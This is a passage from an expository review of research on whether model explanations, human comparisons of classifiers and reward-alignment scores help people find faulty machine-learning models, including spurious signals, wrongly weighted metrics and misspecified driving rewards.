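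Because they knew which models were faulty and which were sound, they could compare the models' explanations using three reliability measures. For heat maps, each measure is based on how similar the pictures are. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four heat-map methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | Tag | Blur |
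|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The faulty model's map for an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and sound models' maps for images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The faulty and sound models' maps for images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Higher values are better in the first row and worse in the other two. The first row shows that heat maps can reveal a tag to someone viewing a tagged image, but are nearly useless for revealing a blur. This is because a heat map can only highlight parts of an image, and a blur has no clear outline.

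The cause-for-concern measure simulates a reviewer who has only ordinary images. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two models' maps looked different. But ordinary images don't contain the tag, so the maps can't highlight it, and a reviewer who noticed something odd couldn't tell what it was. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal.

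The maps also raised false alarms. On tagged images, sound models' maps highlighted the tag even though those models ignored it. In the dog task, these maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map for a faulty model. A reviewer who rejected every model with a highlighted tag would therefore reject sound models too.

Concept scores raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them specifically, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When the researchers tested only for the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, the scores for the faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. A reviewer who doesn't think to test for a tag therefore won't discover it from the scores for wrists and finger joints.

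Influential examples could be misleading. One standard check is whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. If a model relies on tags, the top-ranked images for a tagged pre-puberty image are other tagged images, which all belong to that class. The faulty model can therefore do better on this check than the sound one.

### What people decided

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed models. Participants saw the models' predictions with SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores, influential examples or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split participants into two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the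 median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is neutral, and the researchers conclude that no explanation method led people to reject the model. With a warning, only people who had concept scores rejected it, and the researchers claim this success only for visible signals.

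The success looks smaller when the sound model's ratings are included. Among people who saw concept scores, the warning lowered the faulty model's median rating from 3 to 2 and the sound model's from 4 to 3. The gap stayed at one point, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. People who had the warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one, which is hard to explain except by chance.

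An earlier experiment suggests why people made so little use of the heat maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. All 15 attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background, so the maps contained evidence that the model relied on it.

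In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The median ratings with three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on a spurious background. Most participants said the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Everyone saw heat maps, so we can't tell how much the maps, rather than the predictions, lowered the ratings.

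Participants were firmer about a model trained on mislabelled images, which got medians of 1, 2 and 1. They judged it mostly by its wrong predictions and paid little attention to the maps. This works when a model makes obvious mistakes, but a model that relies on a spurious signal may make very few on data like its training data, leaving people with few errors to notice. The researchers caution that participants may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like, and that people might behave differently with unfamiliar images.

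### Data scientists and tables

Reviewers of AutoML models often work with tabular data, and many have more training than the people in these experiments. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested 11 data scientists and machine-learning researchers at a large technology company. Each received census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and charts from either a GAM or SHAP. Caruana, who had worked on the asthma case, was a co-author.

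The researchers had built in six problems of the kind data scientists meet in their work. One was a leak created by filling in missing values. They replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average. The model learned to associate that age with a high income, and its predictions rose sharply there.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit a model for today | 10 |
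| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| The ages of some high earners had been replaced with 38 | 4 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 |
| The groupings of working hours were arbitrary | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems. The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or the need for more testing counted. The questions also directed participants to the right places, for example by asking about the relationship between age and income. One participant saw the jump at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The problem that most people noticed was one they could have recognised from the date of the data, without any charts.

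Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but the two groups' ratings of whether it was ready for use did not differ detectably. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant.

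People with more machine-learning experience and people who read the charts more accurately were both less willing to deploy the model. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that training helps people use explanations critically.

In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model, with a control group that had no explanation tools. People with GAM or SHAP charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Two interactive tools that the researchers had expected to encourage closer attention did not help either. The researchers attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. A chart quickly provides a plausible answer, while people without one have to examine the data. In exploratory analyses,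 lower confidence and greater scepticism tended to go with more accurate answers.

### Readable models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on whether a model simple enough to read in full avoids these difficulties. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and its predictions, while others saw the same predictions without the formula.

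The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected the model's excessive price less than people who saw only the prediction, although the formula could have helped them notice the error. The second experiment, which used lower prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

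In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, and that estimating first made them look at it properly. They tested this in the fourth experiment by telling some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't told, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less. The message led both groups to correct the price more and essentially eliminated the difference between them.

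These participants judged single predictions and did not have to decide whether the model itself was sound. Most were probably not experts. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that they used the formula themselves to design the odd apartments, because it showed them that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. The formula helped them find a weakness in the model, although it distracted participants who were trying to estimate a price.

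### Recent human studies

Explanations can also mislead by adding accurate but irrelevant detail. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicts Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% a model would get by predicting that everyone passes.

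Eighty-three people reviewed eight candidates alongside the model's decisions. One group saw the candidate's profile and some basic information about the model, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw further charts about the candidate and short profiles of similar candidates. The added information was all correct, but none of it showed what the model relied on. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. In the first group, 12 of 28 people reported problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully identified what the model relied on.

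The experiment by Correll and colleagues suggests that a results page full of correct statistics can make people less suspicious of a bad model, as the extra displays in Drozdal and colleagues' AutoML study may have done. The Correll experiment doesn't show that attributions are useless, because the researchers deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the model.

Studies from 2025 help to explain such results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), 46 people used two disease-screening tools, one trained on balanced data and one on unbalanced data. They relied on the two tools differently, and the researchers suggest that the imbalance may have affected behaviour more than the explanations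 did. This fits the finding that people judged the dog-breed models mainly by their predictions.

The third study, reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), returned to the wolf classifier. In it, 242 people saw a few examples of the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for new images. Anyone who looked only at the animal would do badly, because the model did not judge images as a person would. Uninformative explanations, included as a control, left people worse at predicting a model's answers than no explanation at all. So a poor explanation can do harm even when people are trying to understand the model.

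### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by taking people out of the test. They asked whether explanations contain any information about a spurious signal, whether or not a person could see it. Their method has four steps:

1. Train 100 models on images with a planted signal in one class, and 100 on clean images.
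2. Produce explanations for the predictions of all 200 models.
3. Use the explanations from 70 faulty and 70 sound models to train a classifier that tells the two kinds apart.
4. Test the classifier on explanations from the other 60 models.

The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the range across the three.

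| Explanation | Simple flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept scores | 71–74% | 57–72% |

All the scores are above 50%. For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify the faulty model from its heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see nothing unusual in such maps. The classifier did worst with concept scores, although they were the only explanation that led people to reject a faulty model in the 2022 study. The two teams used different concept methods, and a short list of named concepts is also easier for a person to read than a heat map but gives a classifier less information.

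The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues also found that faulty and sound models produced visibly different maps for images without the tag. Two sound models might also produce different maps because their training began from different random settings, but Cardozo and colleagues trained enough models to separate these chance differences from the effect of the signal.

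*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes the information an explanation contains from the improvement people get from it. It re-analyses two earlier experiments. In the experiment on detecting deception, explanations reliably improved people's decisions. In the experiment on recognising positive and negative opinions, explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, so it is unsurprising that decisions didn't improve. When a model relies on spurious signals, explanations seem to contain the relevant information, but people can't extract it.

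The classifier had a large advantage, though, because it was trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly the same fault, labelled as faulty. The training data did not give the stripe's location, but it showed how explanations change when a model relies on the stripe. The people in Adebayo and colleagues' study, to whom the signal was unknown, had no such examples, and neither does a reviewer with a new dataset.

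To find out how much this matters, researchers could train the classifier on models with squares and stripes and test it on models with noise. If it still did well, software could warn reviewers about signals that nobody had anticipated. If its accuracy fell to about 50%, both papers would support the conclusion that explanations reveal a fault to a reader who already knows what kind to look for. Researchers could also give people the same practice with labelled examples to see how much of the classifier's skill a person can learn.

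Even a successful classifier would need high accuracy to give useful warnings. On the flat shapes, heat maps revealed the square about 80% of the time. If a classifier were 80% accurate on both faulty and sound models, and one model in 20 were faulty, only 17% of its warnings would be correct. At 99% accuracy, 84% of its warnings would be correct.

### Testing a suspicion

Explanations are thus better for testing a suspicion than for raising one. In Adebayo and colleagues' guidance, the reviewer must suspect a particular signal before using any of the methods. The reviewer needs a test image containing that signal to use a heat map or a ranking of training examples, and a set of images showing it to use a concept score. A data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study described the same need: "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate".

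Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare explanations to medical tests such as X-rays, which can show a broken bone but not whether a patient is healthy. They recommend replacing a broad aim such as "debug the model" with a narrow question. In their example, a data scientist suspects that a model relies on the presence of a person to detect tennis rackets, and chooses an explanation that can test this.

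An AutoML tool could apply this by asking users for their suspicions before showing any explanations. The bank's marketing manager could mark the columns that the bank will not know before a call, and the tool could then report how much the model relies on each of them. This uses the manager's knowledge and avoids showing a ranking of 30 columns that all look plausible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest asking people for their own predictions first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's details until they ask for them.

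Once reviewers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, a direct test may be better than any explanation. The researchers who planted the tag tested whether a model relied on it by adding the tag and counting how many predictions changed, rather than by using heat maps. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar test for text that doesn't need edited examples to begin with. It takes cases where the suspected cue is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent.

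In the earlier two-hospital example, this means looking only at healthy patients. The model labels all 200 at the first hospital as having pneumonia and none of the 900 at the second. A reviewer can understand those numbers without knowing what an attribution is.

Counterfactual explanations come close to such a test. The software changes an image just enough to change the model's answer. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the model may be relying on a shortcut if that change should not affect the correct answer, and each counterfactual should ideally alter only one concept so that people can interpret it.

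Naming the concern may change what people do. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer on several measures, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. The researchers had balanced the explanations so that they gave no direct help with the decisions, and could not say why the explanations worked. They may have reminded people to think about fairness. The study measured decisions and did not ask people to find a faulty model, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

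Software may also be able to suggest what a model has wrongly learned. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that isolates the parts of many recordings that best explain a classifier's decisions. Audio models describe each part in words, and a language model looks for recurring ideas. In one case, the method revealed that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause. A word like "laughter" gives a reviewer something to judge, which a highlighted stretch of sound may not. An earlier system, in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), located planted coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its developers expect it to expose such a problem to someone who did not know about it, but the experiments with people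 described above give reason to test that before relying on it.

Automatic suggestions will miss some signals. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each kind of segment as a possible concept. It picked out the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for the stripe or the blur. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding spurious correlations remains difficult even for newer methods that break a network's internal activity into features. A tool that lists suspected signals should therefore prompt reviewers to add their own.

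## Finding the right metric by asking people to compare models

Explanations can help reviewers find out what a model relies on, but they help little when the metric weights errors wrongly. A model that misses most ill patients may still rely on the right features. Somebody has to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and few people can give a number for this.

In metric elicitation, people repeatedly choose between two models, and software works out which metric fits their choices. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for models that give yes-or-no answers. The method relies on comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they rate things on an absolute scale.

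The person sees a confusion matrix for each model, and a single choice between two models reveals little. In the earlier example with 200 ill patients, the choice would show only whether the person considers a miss more or less than 2.9 times as bad as a false alarm. A series of well-chosen pairs can narrow down this ratio.

### One weight and one threshold

The simplest version assumes that the person's metric is linear:

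$$\phi = a \cdot TN + (1-a) \cdot TP$$

Here $TP$ (true positives) is the share of all patients who are ill and flagged, $TN$ (true negatives) is the share who are healthy and not flagged, and $a$ is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 0.5, the metric ranks models in the same order as accuracy.

The numbers of ill and healthy patients are fixed, so each extra true positive means one fewer miss, and each extra true negative means one fewer false alarm. The weights therefore also apply to the two errors, and a miss counts $(1-a)/a$ times as much as a false alarm. With weights of 0.125 and 0.875, a miss counts as much as seven false alarms.

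The weight also determines when a model should flag a patient. Suppose the probability that a patient is ill is $p$. Flagging the patient adds $(1-a)p$ to the metric on average, and not flagging adds $a(1-p)$. Flagging is at least as good when

$$(1-a)\,p \ge a\,(1-p), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \ge a$$

So the best rule is to flag everyone whose probability of illness is at least $a$. Someone who considers a miss as bad as seven false alarms should flag patients whose risk is at least 12.5%, while someone who wants the highest accuracy should flag only those whose risk is at least 50%.

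This saves a lot of computing, because the software can train one model and vary its threshold instead of training a new model for every possible metric. The threshold whose results the person likes best is the weight. But this works only if the model's probabilities are right. If a model gives a risk of 25% to patients who are ill only 12.5% of the time, a person with a ratio of 7 will prefer a threshold of 0.25, and the software will report a ratio of 3.

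### A round of the search

As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the value of the results to the person climbs to a single peak and then falls. Software can therefore find the peak by binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds in each round:

1. Mark five thresholds: the two ends of the range, the midpoint and the two quarter points.
2. Compute the confusion matrix at each threshold.
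3. Ask the person to compare each matrix with the next one along.
4. Keep the half of the range that must contain the peak.
5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then report its midpoint.

In an invented example, a model assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 310 are ill. The doctor answering the questions treats a miss as seven times as bad as a false alarm, although she has never stated this ratio.

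| Threshold | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 690 | 690 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 120 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 550 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 20 | 930 |
| 1 | 310 | 0 | 2,170 |

The doctor sees the error counts but not the last column. She prefers 0.25 to 0, and then 0.25 to 0.5. The peak must lie between 0 and 0.5, so the software discards the upper half and starts the next round with thresholds of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. If she had preferred 0.5 to both its neighbours, it would have kept the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

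Five rounds narrow the search range to a width of about 0.03. According to Hiranandani's doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), three questions a round are enough, so the whole search takes at most 15 questions. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can improve on this rate.

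The same uncertainty in the weight leaves a wider range of possible ratios when the weight is small. After five rounds with no wrong answers, a reported weight of 0.125 means the true weight is between 0.109 and 0.141, so the ratio is between about 6 and 8. A reported weight of 0.031 is consistent with any ratio from about 20 to 63.

### Ten people and a cancer test

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the method on real people. The ten participants were aged 25 to 28, and all had or were studying for a graduate degree. Half had no knowledge of machine learning, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare.

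Participants compared pairs of computer systems for diagnosing breast cancer and chose the one they would prefer their doctor to use. A flow chart and a bar chart showed each system's results for 100 patients. When the search ended, participants went on to compare 15 more randomly drawn pairs, without being told that these were a check on the result.

Six of the ten people ended up with a ratio between 6 and 7, two with a ratio of about 2, and two with a ratio of about 31. Accuracy, which implies a ratio of 1, would have been the wrong metric for all of them. The elicited metric matched at least 13 of the 15 later choices (87%) for nine people and 11 (73%) for the tenth.

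Ali and colleagues note that they had no baseline for these figures, but the thesis describes the check pairs in enough detail to estimate one. The software drew both matrices in a pair at random around a central point. In about half of these pairs, one system has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so any sensible metric will rank it higher. Two linear metrics disagree on a share of the pairs equal to the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees. For someone who weights misses seven times as heavily as false alarms (0.875 to 0.125), the angle from accuracy's equal weights is about 37 degrees, so choosing by accuracy would match about 80% of their choices. Always picking the system with fewer misses would match about 95%.

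A match of 87% or more is therefore less impressive than it looks. The elicited metrics fit people's choices reasonably well, but a test on 15 random pairs can hardly distinguish a ratio of 7 from a much larger one. A stronger test would use pairs on which the elicited metric and a rival metric disagree.

In interviews afterwards, all ten participants said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier. Ali and colleagues take this as support for the method, and it does show why asking for the ratio directly might fail. But some participants may have had no settled ratio to find. Most told Hiranandani that they had preferred the system with fewer misses. Someone who always did so would finish with a weight of 0.016, the lowest the search can return, and the two people with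 a ratio of 31 finished one step above that. Those two may have been following a rule of thumb for most of the search.

Participants also had some problems with the display. After a few rounds, they tended to ignore the bar charts, and some looked only at the misses and false alarms. Some of those who knew machine learning took "labelled as high risk" to mean the true diagnosis instead of the system's prediction. Others wanted to know more about the consequences, such as the stage of the cancer or the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Without these facts, people have to guess how harmful an error would be, and the software then treats their guess as a preference.

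### Whether people would make the same choices again

The check questions came straight after the search, so they don't show whether people would answer the same way on another day. The best evidence on this comes from a different kind of choice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies had 82 participants and up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

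On the three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time. They did so 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs, and answers were less stable on pairs that people found difficult. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so a confirmation step would catch few of these inconsistent answers.

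This pattern partly supports an assumption in the theory of metric elicitation, that people answer wrongly only when the two matrices are almost equally good by their own metric. Under that assumption, Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the error in the elicited weights has an upper bound that grows with the square root of the noise. Close pairs come mostly in the later rounds, when a wrong answer changes the result only slightly. In the cancer study, too, participants seemed to take longer over close pairs, although nobody timed them.

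An early mistake does much more damage, because the search never returns to the part of the range it has discarded. Suppose the doctor in the example makes one mistake in the first round and picks the threshold of 0.5 over 0.25. The software keeps the range from 0.25 to 0.75, which no longer contains her true weight of 0.125. Even if she answers every later question correctly, it will report a weight of about 0.27, a ratio of less than 3 instead of 7.

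Mistakes on easy questions are rare, but 15 questions give people many chances to be inconsistent. If five of them were as hard as the kidney dilemmas, each with a 13% chance of an unusual answer, the chance of at least one unusual answer would be about 50%. People may be more consistent with confusion matrices, because two matrices differ in only two numbers, whereas the kidney patients differed in five ways. No published study appears to have run the full search twice with the same people.

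A tool could guard against early mistakes by repeating the first few questions at the end, with the two sides swapped, and starting again if the answers differ. It could also state the result in words, such as "you treated one missed cancer as being as bad as seven false alarms", and ask whether that seems right. Ali and colleagues recommend also asking people for a rough guess at the ratio, which would provide the missing baseline.

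### Learning a metric for AutoML

An AutoML tool could ask such questions before its main search. *Personalized Automated Machine Learning* (Kulbach, Philipp and Thoma, 2020) introduces a version that can learn more complicated metrics. The tool first runs for an hour on each of several standard metrics and keeps every pipeline it tries. The user then sees pairs of these pipelines and chooses one from each pair. A neural network learns to predict the choices from the pipelines' scores on the standard metrics, and its output becomes the objective for a final AutoML run.

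Kulbach and colleagues tested this on six datasets with simulated users who always followed a fixed rule. Some chose the pipeline with higher accuracy, and others chose the one with the higher F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found. After 100 choices, the network correctly predicted at least 93% of new choices by either kind of user. For users who chose by a weighted sum of many metrics, the figure fell as low as 69% on one dataset.

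The final models were worse than these predictions suggest. Even when the metric was learned from 1,000 choices, searching with it produced models that scored about 7 points lower in accuracy, on average, than optimising accuracy directly. For F1, the gap was about 6 points. On one dataset, the network predicted 98% of choices correctly, but the final model had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.98 when the search optimised F1 directly.

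One likely reason is that the network learned from random pairs, many of them easy, whereas a search has to tell the best candidates apart. The search may also have favoured pipelines that the network wrongly rated highly, as in the winner's curse. A metric that predicts people's choices well can therefore still be a poor objective. The cancer study measured only how well the metrics predicted choices, so its results don't show how good a model AutoML would find by optimising them.

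### Goals other than accuracy

A metric based on the confusion matrix leaves out everything else the user cares about, such as energy or money. Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning*, consider algorithms that return a range of models, from frugal to accurate. Plotted on a chart, these models form a trade-off curve, on which each more accurate model uses more energy. Several standard formulas can score such a curve, but choosing one takes expert knowledge. In their method, the user instead picks the better curve from each of several pairs, and the software learns a formula from these choices.

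With simulated users, 28 comparisons were enough, and using up to 140 made little difference. Some of these users judged curves by hypervolume, which measures the area a curve covers on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimising the learned formula gave an average hypervolume of 0.76, compared with 0.77 from optimising hypervolume directly and 0.52 from optimising a formula that rewards widely spread curves. Giovanelli and colleagues limit the method to two goals in practice because people would struggle to compare surfaces in three or more dimensions.

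*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for costs and benefits, such as money and response time, to the metric. Its software finds the weight of each term with a separate binary search. On synthetic data with simulated answers, it recovered the true weights almost exactly, but at a tolerance of 0.001 it needed 120 questions for two classes and two extra terms, and 200 for three of each. At the tolerance of 0.05 used in the cancer study, the same procedure would take 60 and 100 questions, which is still a lot for a busy doctor.

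The procedure also requires a curve showing how much accuracy would be lost for each saving, and Bhateja and colleagues invented the one used in this test. They warn that the software learns one person's preferences. A doctor may want fast answers so they can treat more patients, while each patient would rather have an accurate one. An employee with a deadline may choose a fast model that the employer pays to run.

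In all these methods, people still have to understand what they are comparing. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, suggest that non-experts may find real cases easier to compare than tables of proportions. They study models that can give several possible answers instead of one, and want to find out how much of this imprecision a user will accept in return for fewer errors. Each question asks the user to choose between two models after seeing their answers on a few cases, together with the correct answers. In tests with a simulated user, five questions with 4 to 12 cases each were enough. The cases need careful selection, because a user who sees only cases that the more definite model gets right will always prefer that model.

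### Faults that comparisons do not reveal

Metric elicitation is designed to correct the weighting of errors without relying on a reviewer to notice that the usual metric is wrong. A tool could compare the elicited ratio with the one implied by the metric the user first picked, and warn the user if they were far apart. The extensions can also cover some goals that a metric leaves out, including fairness between groups, which Hiranandani's version addresses.

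The method can't reveal a wrong label, because a confusion matrix, like other scores, is calculated from the recorded labels. At the hospital that predicted medical costs, a "miss" would have been a patient the algorithm hadn't flagged who went on to cost a lot. A doctor would probably have read it as a very sick patient who got no help, and might have said that one miss was as bad as seven false alarms. The search would then have found the right threshold for that ratio, but the model would still have been biased against Black patients.

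Comparing models also does not reveal leaks or spurious signals. In the cancer study, each pair of systems was a single model with two different thresholds, so any leak or spurious signal would have affected both. Comparing models that use different features would not help much either, because a leak makes a model's table look better and people will tend to choose that model.

Showing people real cases might expose some of these faults. A person who sees a picture of a shoe labelled "shirt" can object. But the hospital's records would not have looked wrong in this way, because their costs were accurate.

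If a team finds a leak in the data and retrains the model, it can keep the ratio from the earlier answers and use it to set the new threshold, because the ratio describes the consequences of errors. If the team changes the label, say from cost to illness, a "miss" means something different, and the team has to ask the questions again.

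## Showing how far a reward function agrees with human rankings

Metric elicitation builds a metric from people's choices. Often, though, somebody has already written an objective and wants to know whether it is wrong. To test it, people can judge some sample results, and software can report how often the objective matches their judgements. Researchers have tried this mainly on reward functions, which are hard to judge by reading, as the experts working with the Hungry Thirsty grid world found.

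### How the score works

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for projects in which one person knows the task and another writes the reward function. A trajectory is the record of what a program did from start to finish. The person who knows the task ranks some trajectories from best to worst. The software works out the total reward that each of them would earn, which gives a second ranking, and compares the two rankings pair by pair:

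$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

- $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order.
- $Q$ is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders.
- $X_0$ is the number of pairs on which only the reward function has a tie.
- $Y_0$ is the number of pairs on which only the person has a tie.

Without ties, the score is the share of pairs on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

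The calculation needs no training, so a designer gets an answer at once and doesn't have to judge the reward by how one particular learner performed. Differences between rewards that have no effect on behaviour also don't affect the score. For example, the rewards $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ and $[0, 0, 10, 10]$ get the same score because they rank every trajectory the same way.

### A fault in a driving reward

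Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky drive that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Rank by reward | Rank by the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky drive | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
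| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The person and the reward function agree on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the sixth, the person would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, but the reward function ranks the risky drive higher. Few people would notice this fault from the three original numbers, which put the three outcomes in a sensible order.

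A designer can't tell from the score alone how bad the fault is. A reward function that ranked staying parked above a successful trip, and ranked every other pair correctly, would also score 0.67, but it would produce a car that never moves. The designer therefore has to see which pair is in the wrong order.

A reward function can get a perfect score and still be faulty. If the designer changes the crash penalty to −100, the risky drive earns −1, the two rankings match and the score rises to 1. But the new reward function still ranks driving above parking whenever the risk of a crash is below 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 6 for the original. Knox calls this break-even risk the indifference point in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. He converts it into kilometres driven per collision, which he can compare with the record of human drivers, including drunk teenagers. If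 each trip were 10 km long, the original reward function would break even at roughly one crash every 60 km. Most people would see that this is absurd, even though a penalty of −50 might look reasonable.

Knox's simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Everyone agrees that staying parked is better. Of nine reward functions for self-driving cars that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher total. Knox illustrates how this can happen with a car that earns 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. After four steps and a crash it has earned 3, while the parked car has earned nothing. All nine functions came from published research, so experts evidently need the check too.

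Other faults lie outside the table of rewards. Knox mentions a designer who sets a penalty of a million for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving. If the learning software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as some does, the collision penalty becomes no larger than the reward for arriving. Discounting can have a similar effect. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a minute away keeps only about 0.2% of its value, so it barely affects what the learner does. An alignment score will reveal such problems only if the software computes it from the rewards as the learner will receive them.

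Knox and MacGlashan described checks of this kind in a 2024 paper. According to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, those checks give a yes-or-no answer, and the coefficient adds a measure of how closely the reward function agrees with human rankings. That helps a designer choose between two imperfect reward functions or tell whether the latest change was an improvement.

### Eleven practitioners and three displays

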